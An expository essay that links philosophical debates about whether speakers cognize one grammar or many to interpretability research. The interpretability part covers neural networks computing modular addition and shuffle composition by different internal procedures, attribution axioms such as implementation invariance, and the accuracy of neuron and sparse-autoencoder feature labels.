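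Evans and Davies wanted to show that a speaker can have one grammar and not another that generates the same sentences. Balcarras argues that on a natural account of what it is to have a grammar, anyone who has one has many. Chomsky used the word "cognize" for the relation between speakers and their grammars, since it differs so much from ordinary knowledge. According to *functionalism*, cognizing a grammar is a matter of being in a state with certain typical causes and effects. The account that Balcarras examines adds that this state is a computational state of the brain. His argument goes roughly like this:

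1. A speaker cognizes ordinary English grammar because her brain stands in some relation, N, to that grammar, and N has the right effects. The main one is that when she hears an expression, she typically takes it to mean what the grammar assigns to it.
2. There is a "bent" grammar that agrees with the ordinary one about every expression shorter than 100,000 words. It assigns absurd meanings to longer ones. For example, an enormous description that begins "the swan boat race trophy case lock key" means the same as "the cat".
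3. We can pair grammars so that the ordinary grammar and the bent one are partners. We then define a new relation, N\*, which a speaker has to a grammar whenever she has N to its partner. So she has N\* to the bent grammar.
4. N\* has the right effects too, because she typically takes expressions to mean what the bent grammar assigns to them.
5. She therefore cognizes the bent grammar as well, along with many others.

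Step 4 can be true even if nobody would ever take the enormous description to mean "the cat", because the word "typically" allows exceptions. The ordinary grammar needs exceptions too, since it assigns a meaning to a noun 300 trillion words long, which no speaker could take in. If 100,000 words is too short a limit, Balcarras can raise it to 300 trillion.

The argument implies that nobody cognizes any grammar if cognizing requires that only one relation has the right effects, and that everyone cognizes grammars that contradict one another if it doesn't. Either result is a problem for Chomsky's view that expressions have their meanings for a speaker because of the grammar she cognizes. Balcarras is inclined to give up that view, but he claims to have shown only that it can't be combined with functionalism.

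N\* looks like a relabelling trick, and most of the replies Balcarras considers are attempts to exclude it. One reply is that cognizing a grammar always gives the speaker tacit knowledge of what every expression means, even those too long for her ever to use. He answers that this further knowledge is also a theoretical state, defined by its causes and effects, so we can relabel it along with the grammar.

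Another reply is to choose the most natural of the grammars that a speaker cognizes. This would exclude the bent ones, but it could also exclude the right one. Linguists have shown that for every minimalist grammar, there is a grammar of another kind that generates the same sentences with the same structures from an exponentially larger set of rules. The smaller grammar may be more natural, but a brain could use the larger one.

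A third reply, closer to Evans and Davies, requires the causal organisation of the speaker's brain to have the same structure as the grammar's derivations. Balcarras concedes that this excludes many rivals. It would distinguish a speaker who uses 100 axioms for Evans's language from one who uses 21, so his argument doesn't revive Quine's doubt about such cases. The remaining rivals have the same structure but different contents. Balcarras imagines a speaker called Floyd, whose grammar really is bent and makes every definite description of 100,000 words or more mean "the cat". A grammar that makes them mean "the mouse" instead has derivations with exactly the same structure, so Floyd's brain matches both grammars if it matches either.

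Christopher Peacocke developed an account similar to Davies's but required more than a matching structure. For him, Floyd uses the cat rule only if a state with the information that a phrase is a very long description would, in the right conditions, cause a state with the information that the phrase means the cat. No state in Floyd would do this for the mouse. Balcarras says these informational states can't be beliefs, because a student in a phonology class might come to believe the axioms of the grammar she already cognizes without coming to believe everything that follows from them. If they are instead theoretical states defined by their place in the account of cognizing, we can relabel them too.

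Evans and Davies would have to deny that these states get their contents only from their place in that account if they wanted to resist the argument. They would then also be denying the assumption that relabelled states have all the right effects. (Balcarras tests only Peacocke's wording, because Peacocke and Davies each said that their accounts were equivalent.) Evans seems to have good grounds for this denial. His dispositions end in judgements, for example that an utterance is true if John is bald, and these are connected to much more than language. Someone who judges that John is bald may buy him a hat. If we relabelled her judgement as one about Harry, we could no longer explain why she bought the hat for John.

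This answer works for Evans's hundred sentences, but it helps less with Floyd, who will never reach the end of a description that long and so never makes a judgement about it. Davies might say that Floyd would think of a cat if he had more time and memory. But Davies would then have to specify which changes to Floyd's brain would add memory without altering his grammar, and the appeal to extra memory was supposed to establish what his grammar is. Balcarras allows that scientists might find something in Floyd's brain that corresponds to the cat rule, even if Floyd never uses it. He thinks this would be good evidence that Floyd's language contains the rule, but he denies that facts about the brain must be what makes this true.

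## Trained networks that compute the same mapping in different ways

For some small networks, unlike language models, the complete list of inputs and outputs would fit in a short file. In *modular addition*, for example, a network might add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and return the remainder after dividing by 59, which gives only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12 in place of 59, so three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Evans had to imagine two speakers who agreed on a hundred sentences but differed internally, while researchers can train networks on modular addition and examine how they compute the answers.

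In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared one-layer transformers that had ordinary attention with ones whose attention weights they had fixed so that attention could only add its two inputs together. Both kinds learned to get every sum right. Zhong and colleagues argued that the first kind follows the procedure now called the "clock", which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a similar network, and that the second follows a new one, which they called the "pizza".

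### The clock and the pizza

Both procedures start by placing the numbers around a circle. The number *a* gets the coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, *p* is how many numbers there are, and *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing. On an ordinary clock face, *p* is 12 and *k* is 1, so each hour takes up 30°.

The clock procedure then has two more steps:

1. Add the two angles by multiplying coordinates: cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*, and sin *w*(*a*+*b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*.
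2. Give each candidate answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), which is highest for the right answer.

The pizza procedure never adds the angles:

1. Take the midpoint of the two points, which usually lies inside the circle. Its coordinates are cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) times (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)), so it lies on a line through the centre at half the total angle.
2. Double that angle using absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*.
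3. Give each candidate *c* a score of about |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*).

The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can perform. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, and those are easy to build from *ReLU* units, which replace negative numbers with zero.

On a clock face, 11 + 3 = 2. The numbers 11 and 3 are represented by the points (0.87, −0.5) and (0, 1), at 330° and 90°. The clock algorithm multiplies their coordinates and gets (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint, (0.43, 0.25), which is at 30°. Subtracting absolute values gives 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18. With the axes turned by 45°, the same subtraction gives 0.48 − 0.13 = 0.35. The point (0.18, 0.35) is at about 63°, so 2 gets the highest score (0.40), ahead of 3 (0.35) and 1 (0.34).

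With exact doubling, the pizza's score for 2 would have been 0.5. The next table uses the exact formulas for four sums that all come to 2.

| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Midpoint | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | (0.87, 0.50) | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | (0.43, 0.25) | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The pizza method fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, and all opposite pairs have the same midpoint, the centre. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers far apart on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention got 100% with three circles.

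Two main measurements distinguish the clock and pizza procedures. *Distance irrelevance* compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, *a* − *b*, to how much it varies among all pairs. It should be low for a pizza, since a pizza's score depends on the difference. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly small changes to the two numbers' vectors affect the scores. It should be near 100% for a pizza and lower for a clock.

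| Network | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention ("pizza") | 0.17 | 99.37% |
| Ordinary attention ("clock") | 0.85 | 33.36% |

They also checked how well each formula predicted the fixed-attention network's scores, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) made artificial scores from each procedure and found that the terms of either one explained 81% of the variance in the other's, so a network that follows one procedure will always fit the other's formula fairly well. The 75% is therefore weaker evidence for the clock procedure than it seems.

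Zhong and colleagues also varied the mix of ordinary and fixed attention. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly became pizzas, and those with more became clocks, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to become clocks. Some networks may have been hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. The two types also don't cover every trained network, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles.

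### Whether the outputs really are the same

If a network's output is defined as the answer with the highest score, the two networks match on the complete list of inputs and outputs. But each network also returns 59 scores for every sum, and those differ. The distance irrelevance metric is calculated from these scores alone. Someone who thinks a long enough list suffices can therefore argue that the pizza and the clock never computed the same mapping, and that the full scores were enough to tell them apart without looking inside.

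Zhong and colleagues nearly agree. They observed pizza networks whose circuits were more complicated than the three steps above, and proved that a family of simple symmetric combinations of the two numbers' coordinates must contain the factor cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2). They therefore defined a pizza by the pattern in the scores rather than by the actual circuit. So when they say that a network implements the pizza algorithm, they are partly making a claim about its outputs.

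*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, two ReLU networks whose final outputs match must also match layer by layer, apart from special cases that almost never arise. If that is right, networks that use different procedures will usually differ somewhere in their exact outputs. But the paper notes that the outputs of real networks match only approximately. A user who sees only the winning answer also gets much less information than the theorem assumes, and so cannot tell the clock procedure from the pizza procedure.

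### One algorithm or two

Two related papers from 2025 challenged the claim that clocks and pizzas differ. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that both are versions of a procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, the remainders of a number from 0 to 90 after division by 7 and by 13 determine the number. If they are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers (a *coset*), and only one number is in both sets.

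That can't work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues proposed that networks use a looser method, in which each neuron responds when the answer lies in a certain stretch of one of the circles. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are scattered on another, so a few stretches have only the right answer in common. The number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of *p*, and their trained networks followed this pattern. They also replaced the neurons of many networks, with and without attention, by simple formulas of the predicted kind, and in many of them accuracy didn't fall.

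Clocks and pizzas may still differ in some respects, and McCracken and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They compare the situation to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of points, which programmers can write with different data structures, so that two programs doing the same search take different steps. Any two procedures for one mapping share *some* description, if only "gets the right answer", so sharing one doesn't make them identical. The description that clocks and pizzas share does have content, since it rules out a network that looks up all 3,481 answers.

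In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza. They took groups of neurons that use the same circle and recorded the input to those neurons for every pair of numbers. If the clock network had already added the angles at this stage, the points would lie on the edge of a circle. In both networks the points filled a disc, as the midpoints between pairs of points on a circle do. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally, and that both kinds of transformer use the same algorithm.

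Their own statistics are more mixed than this. They trained hundreds of networks and compared the two kinds using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was only 0.03 for where the neurons respond most strongly, against 0.17 or more between either kind and a network that receives its two inputs side by side. It was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, and they label the latter a very strong difference. They also found some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks that partly respond to the sum of the angles, as expected for the clock. The ordinary-attention network seems to work mostly like the pizza and partly like the clock, and the original measurements of its scores remain valid.

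They also weakened the measurements as evidence for the clock. The network that receives its inputs side by side has no attention with which to multiply them, yet it has high distance irrelevance and low gradient symmetricity, as a clock should. The networks in the recent paper *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained on sums with 31 numbers, all had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990. This is good evidence that they aren't pizzas, but not that they add angles the way a clock does.

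Church saw many degrees of strictness in deciding when two rules are the same. Under a loose standard, the networks trained on modular addition all use one algorithm, but under a strict one they may use thousands, because they also differ in which circles they use. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which circles a network uses.

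### Three readings of networks that combine shuffles

The second case concerns the 120 possible shuffles of five cards. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120, and the task is to identify which one. The complete list of inputs and outputs therefore has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles, with this way of combining them, a *group*.

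Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, thought that networks do this with matrices. A *representation* of the group assigns a matrix to each shuffle, so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On their reading, a network:

1. turns the shuffles *a* and *b* into matrices;
2. multiplies the matrices;
3. scores each candidate *c* by multiplying the result by the matrix for undoing *c* and adding up the diagonal, which gives the highest total when *c* is the right answer.

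The clock is a special case, in which the matrices are rotations.

The paper gives evidence for each step. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the main network's scores, and the weights that read in the shuffles contained almost nothing else. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product matrix of the more important representation raised the network's error from almost zero to worse than guessing. Networks with different starting weights used different representations, so they too gave the same outputs for the same inputs but computed them differently.

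In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same set-up and saw no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They found neurons that test where one card ends up, such as whether the card in place 1 moves to place 5. If the first shuffle moves that card to place 3, it ends in place 5 only if the second shuffle moves the card in place 3 to place 5. The neuron receives one number for the place where the first shuffle puts the card, and another for the place from which the second shuffle would take a card to place 5. These numbers cancel exactly when the two places are the same. With enough such tests, the network can identify the combined shuffle. The shuffles that send a given card to a given place form a coset, so Stander and colleagues called these *coset circuits*.

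More than 99% of the neurons in their 228 networks showed at least some of the pattern this reading predicts, and most showed it almost perfectly. In 126 of the 128 networks trained on five cards, removing the neurons that didn't show it left accuracy unchanged. They also tried several interventions on these 128 networks:

| Intervention | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the weights that read in the two shuffles | 1% |
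| Reverse the sign of one shuffle's numbers | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last row is the most informative. ReLU discards negative totals, so a single neuron misses half of the cases where the numbers fail to cancel. The absolute value would catch all of them. If the network is checking for cancellation, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should therefore reduce its error, even though it was never trained that way. The average error did fall, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹². Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix reading does not predict this improvement.

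Most of the earlier evidence fitted both readings. Stander and colleagues proved that counting the cosets two shuffles share gives totals that correlate with the sums of the matrices' diagonals, so the scores would look much the same under either reading. Researchers revised the reading after examining single neurons more closely and then running interventions chosen because the two readings implied different results. No new row in the list of inputs and answers contributed to the revision.

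The readings also differ on which networks are alike. The neurons for one type of coset lined up with one representation in some runs and with another in other runs. These are two different circuits under the matrix reading but the same circuit under the coset reading. So the number of ways trained networks compute this mapping depends partly on which reading is right.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third reading that contains parts of both. In the most common representation, each shuffle's matrix rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each neuron's weights can be written in terms of two vectors from a set like this and the matrices that move them. The weights therefore contain the matrices of the first reading, but those matrices serve to move vectors around a small set,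 and where a vector lands determines which coset the shuffle is in.

They tested their reading by trying to use it to prove that the networks were accurate. Trying all 14,400 inputs will always reveal a network's accuracy, but an accurate explanation ought to make it possible to *prove* that accuracy is high with less work. With their explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, about three times faster than by trying every input. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The test favours the third reading, although more than half of the networks fell short of that guarantee, and it isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from the explanation and how much from the method of proof. An explanation used this way also does something the complete list can't, because it saves someone from going through the list.

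Researchers still describe these networks in different terms. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes them as using representations, and lists as an open problem why they learn different ones from different random starts. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also uses the language of representations. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that cosets, exact or approximate, are universal.

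Networks can compute even very simple mappings in different ways. In *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained one network to produce the weights of others that add up the absolute values of several numbers (the *L1 norm*). They found three procedures, only one of which they had expected. That one handles the positive and negative parts of each number separately and adds the results.

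### Comparing interpretations without finding them

Each of these comparisons took a lot of work, and researchers first had to say what each network was doing. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is. They define an interpretation as a simpler causal model that abstracts the network's circuit, and they call any network that fits it one of its *implementations*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations. In practice they require only approximate equivalence, which means that every implementation of either interpretation is close to some implementation of the other.

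Their procedure produces a score called *congruity*:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter to the task. These should keep the same interpretation.
2. Check whether the first network's internal states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. "Closer" means that a linear formula can predict one set of states from the other more accurately.
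3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat many times.

If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, giving a score near 1. If it is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this where they knew the answer. The task was to say whether a sequence of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the sequence and two that count, and made 100 networks from each. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting averaged 0.01, so the score also picked up that two ways of sorting have more in common than sorting and counting do. (The networks' accuracy was 96% or better, so their lists of answers were nearly but not exactly the same.)

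Sun and Toneva then studied language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier findings, but models in one family also share much of their design and training, which could make their internal states similar whatever algorithm they use. Two Pythia models were also unexpectedly close to particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. Their method doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but researchers must already know which parts of a model belong to the circuit in order to make the variants.

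A last experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting words and naming parts of speech. Their congruence was 0.48 for words in general and higher for full stops and closing brackets, as one might expect if predicting this punctuation and naming parts of speech both depend mostly on grammar.

Under the definition of equivalence, two interpretations are the same when they are true of exactly the same networks. This makes the definition extensional, but it compares sets of networks rather than inputs and outputs. Sorting and counting give the same answers for every sequence, but they are true of different networks, so they are different interpretations under this definition. A defender of lists could welcome this, since an interpretation could still be stated as a list, with networks in place of input–output pairs.

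But deciding which networks belong on the list takes two further choices. The first is how to measure the distance between implementations. Sun and Toneva compare the values of the hidden states on the task's inputs, which are much like the working columns in the table for the sum rule and the two-question rule. Two networks whose hidden states match on all those inputs are at distance zero, even if forcing a state to some other value would affect them differently. The second choice is which alignment maps to allow when deciding whether a network fits an interpretation. If every map is allowed, an interpretation can fit nearly any network, so researchers have to restrict the maps on other grounds for the definition to separate networks that fit from those that don't.

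The definition also counts two interpretations as one if they fit exactly the same possible networks, just as a list of possible shapes can't distinguish having three sides from having three angles. The two interpretations count as one even if someone thinks that only one of them explains the network's answer.

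## Attribution methods and feature labels defined by cases

Researchers in two areas of interpretability already judge explanations by lists of inputs and outputs. Those who study *feature attribution* divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input, and many of them require the same division for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Others write short labels for neurons, such as "days of the week", and count a label as correct if it covers the inputs that activate the neuron.

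### Dividing the credit for an output

An attribution method gives each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, a number for its contribution to the output. It measures contributions against a *baseline*, an input that carries no information, such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found that experiments couldn't distinguish a faulty method from a faulty network, so they looked for axioms that any good method should satisfy. One axiom, *implementation invariance*, requires a method to give identical attributions to any two networks that return equal outputs for all inputs. In effect, attributions must pass a substitution test, in which a network is swapped for another with the same complete list of inputs and outputs and the attributions must stay the same.

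Their own method, *integrated gradients*, satisfies the axiom. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit, even though the output would have been 0 without it. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. For input number i of a network F, the attribution is:

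(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions always add up to the difference between F(x) and F(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues also describe two small networks that match on every input. When neither input is negative, they work as follows:

- Network f subtracts 1 and the second input from the first input, then replaces a negative result with zero.
- Network g subtracts 1 from the first input and replaces a negative result with zero. It then subtracts the second input and again replaces a negative result with zero.

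The extra step in g matters only when the first input is below 1, and then both networks return 0 anyway. For the inputs 3 and 1, both return 1.

With a baseline of 0 and 0, the straight line passes through the points (3α, α). The output stays at zero until α reaches one half. After that, its gradient is 1 for the first input and −1 for the second. The average gradients are therefore ½ and −½, and the attributions for both networks are 3 × ½ = 1.5 and 1 × (−½) = −0.5.

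DeepLIFT, another attribution method, works backwards through a network one step at a time. It divides each step's change in output from the baseline by its change in input, and multiplies these ratios together.

| | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Extra step | none | input rises from −1 to 2, output from 0 to 2: ratio ⅔ |
| Last step | input rises from −1 to 1, output from 0 to 1: ratio ½ | input and output both rise from 0 to 1: ratio 1 |
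| Credit for the first input | 3 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 |
| Credit for the second input | −1 × ½ = −0.5 | −1 × 1 = −1 |

The chain rule ensures that multiplying gradients in this way gives the same answer however the network divides the work into steps. Multiplying ratios of larger changes can give different answers. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which also passes credit backwards, breaks the axiom for the same reason.

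### Questions about the mapping and about the mechanism

Whether DeepLIFT's result is a mistake depends on the question being asked. f and g might come from two training runs with different starting weights, and that difference doesn't matter to a doctor who wants to know which part of a retinal photograph led to a diagnosis. Sundararajan and colleagues used their method to find that the word "charles" pushed a question classifier towards classifying questions as yes-or-no. Any network with the same complete list of inputs and outputs would have the same fault, so it makes sense to describe the fault without mentioning the mechanism.

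Someone who wants to know how g works may prefer DeepLIFT. The last step of g subtracts 1 from 2, and DeepLIFT's credits are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients don't reveal those numbers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom because attributions might otherwise carry information about a network's architecture, but a mechanistic researcher would welcome that information. Still, a method can be sensitive to the mechanism without describing it accurately. DeepLIFT's credits for f are 1.5 and −0.5, and f never computes either number.

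An invariant method cannot show which rule a network uses to check whether two digits differ. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics, changes the inputs from their baseline values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects. For the digits 1 and 1, changing either digit first raises the output from 0 to 1, and changing the other lowers it back to 0. Each digit therefore gets zero credit on average, whether the network uses the sum rule or the two-question rule. Sundararajan and colleagues accept a similar limit, concluding that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

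The complete list of inputs and outputs determines the attributions only once someone has chosen a method and a baseline, which the list doesn't include. Suppose a network returns the smaller of its two inputs and receives 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 and 0. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley–Shubik gives half to each. Both methods satisfy implementation invariance, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

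For language models, even a list of the outputs for every possible text may not determine the attributions. Integrated gradients tre  each word as a vector and follow a straight line to it from a vector of zeros, passing through vectors that no text could produce. Two models could match on every text but differ on those vectors, and so receive different attributions. The axiom that models with the same outputs for all inputs receive the same attributions therefore applies only if "all inputs" includes those vectors.

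### Labels as sets of strings

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron strongly and summarised what they had in common. It then used the label to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other texts, and the label's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

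Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) state in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that most such work aims for a label that approximates the mapping from inputs to the neuron's activation in a form people can understand. They show that nearly all published scoring methods compare only two lists, the neuron's activations on a set of inputs and a record of which of those inputs the label covers. Their example is a neuron that activates on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. *Recall* is the share of activating pictures that the label covers, and *precision* is the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron. The last column gives the number of pictures that activate the neuron and are covered by the label, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions.

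| Label | Recall | Precision | Both ÷ either |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet" and "dog" have the same precision, so neither measure alone can single out "pet". Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues examined, only five reliably gave lower scores both to labels that were too broad and to labels that were too narrow. But if the dogs and the cat all wear collars and the other animals don't, "animal in a collar" gets the same score as "pet" on all 18, because any score computed from the two lists must be the same for labels that apply to the same cases.

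*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines a label's meaning as a set of strings. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000", "2001", "the year before 2002" and so on. The label is correct if the neuron activates on every string in the set and no others, which researchers can test on a finite sample.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-4 labels, all with scores of at least 0.8 (the top 0.6%). To check whether a label covered too much, they had another model list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. To check whether it covered too little, they searched a large collection of texts for other things that activated the neuron. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

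Labels this inaccurate could get high scores because the original test used only ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that one of the five random texts will contain it and reveal the mistake.

Huang and colleagues also tested labels by intervention. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, patching in its value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They found no single neuron that could change an answer this way, so they also swapped the values of many neurons at once. Except in tasks about numbers, the neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as random ones.

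A defender of lists can accept this result. Huang and colleagues also chose neurons without labels, by how closely their activations followed the relevant words, and those neurons had much larger effects. The lists of activations contained useful causal information that the labels had lost.

The wording of the labels is also vague. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to tell which strings count as "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead. A program would specify the set of strings exactly, though many programs would specify the same set.

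### One neuron with three labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined neurons in the last layer of the language model BERT by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date ("On 20 August 2010, …"). In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have had a clear and convincing label for the neuron.

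This was typical, as annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections. They found patterns in 80% of the sets of sentences that scored highest for a neuron and 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in activation space, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is that the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so their top sentences do too. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten highest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. The third is that people see patterns that aren't there.

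Someone who thinks a long enough list suffices can fairly object that the annotators read only ten sentences out of as many as 200,000, and a label that fits the ten most extreme cases may fit very little else. Longer lists do rule out many patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether individual words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection of texts, 23% to 30% of the pairs of words and neurons showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, which contained very different texts.

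### A feature for S that stays off for "short"

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now often label the *features* of a *sparse autoencoder* instead. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. (The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* complains that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for the property of the input that it represents. Here it means the part inside.)

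Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features that seem to detect a word's first letter. In one autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 activates on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 activates on "short" and its variants. It includes a small amount of the "starts with S" direction and activates strongly enough to make up for the inactive feature 6510. Removing feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's tendency to name S as the first letter of "short". The removal had no significant effect if the researchers first took the S direction out of the feature.

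Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption* and trace it to the training penalty for using many features at once. Every "short" starts with S, so the autoencoder can use one fewer feature by storing the S direction inside the feature for "short" and switching off the general feature for words starting with S. They reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it learned to leave the more general one off when both were present. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

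Like the induction head that copies the wrong token on 3% of inputs, feature 6510 could be described as making errors or as following a rule with exceptions. Its training history favours the second description. Leaving the feature off for "short" reduced the penalty, so on the selected-effect account the exception is part of the feature's function. The irregular boundary comes from the researchers' tool rather than the language model, since the model can still spell "short".

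Such exceptions may have little effect on common scores. *C²R* (2026) presents a training method that reduces absorption, and finds that the method makes no significant difference to automated label scores. The test used only 15 new samples per feature, and these may rarely include any of the few words that the feature leaves out.

### Where label scores stand in late 2026

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), two scoring systems dominate. In OpenAI's system, a model guesses the activation on each token. Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, costs about 150 times less because a model only has to judge whether a passage fits the label.

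Researchers have also replaced one-shot labelling with agents that propose a label, test it and revise it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called DAFI that writes one label for what activates a feature and another for what the feature makes the model more likely to say. The input label scores high only if the feature activates on texts that fit the label and stays off for similar texts that don't. The output label scores higher for covering words that the feature promotes and lower for covering words that it suppresses. Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with an earlier agent called SAGE, a method called Token Change, and Anthropic's general-purpose agent Claude Code.

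| Method | Features tested | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | not applicable |
| Token Change | 100 | not applicable | 27.8% |
| Claude Code, without a budget limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% |

These scores are much better than those of the 2023 labels, although the tests and components differ. Descriptions of what activates a feature now usually score well on tests of this kind, but descriptions of its effects still score much worse.

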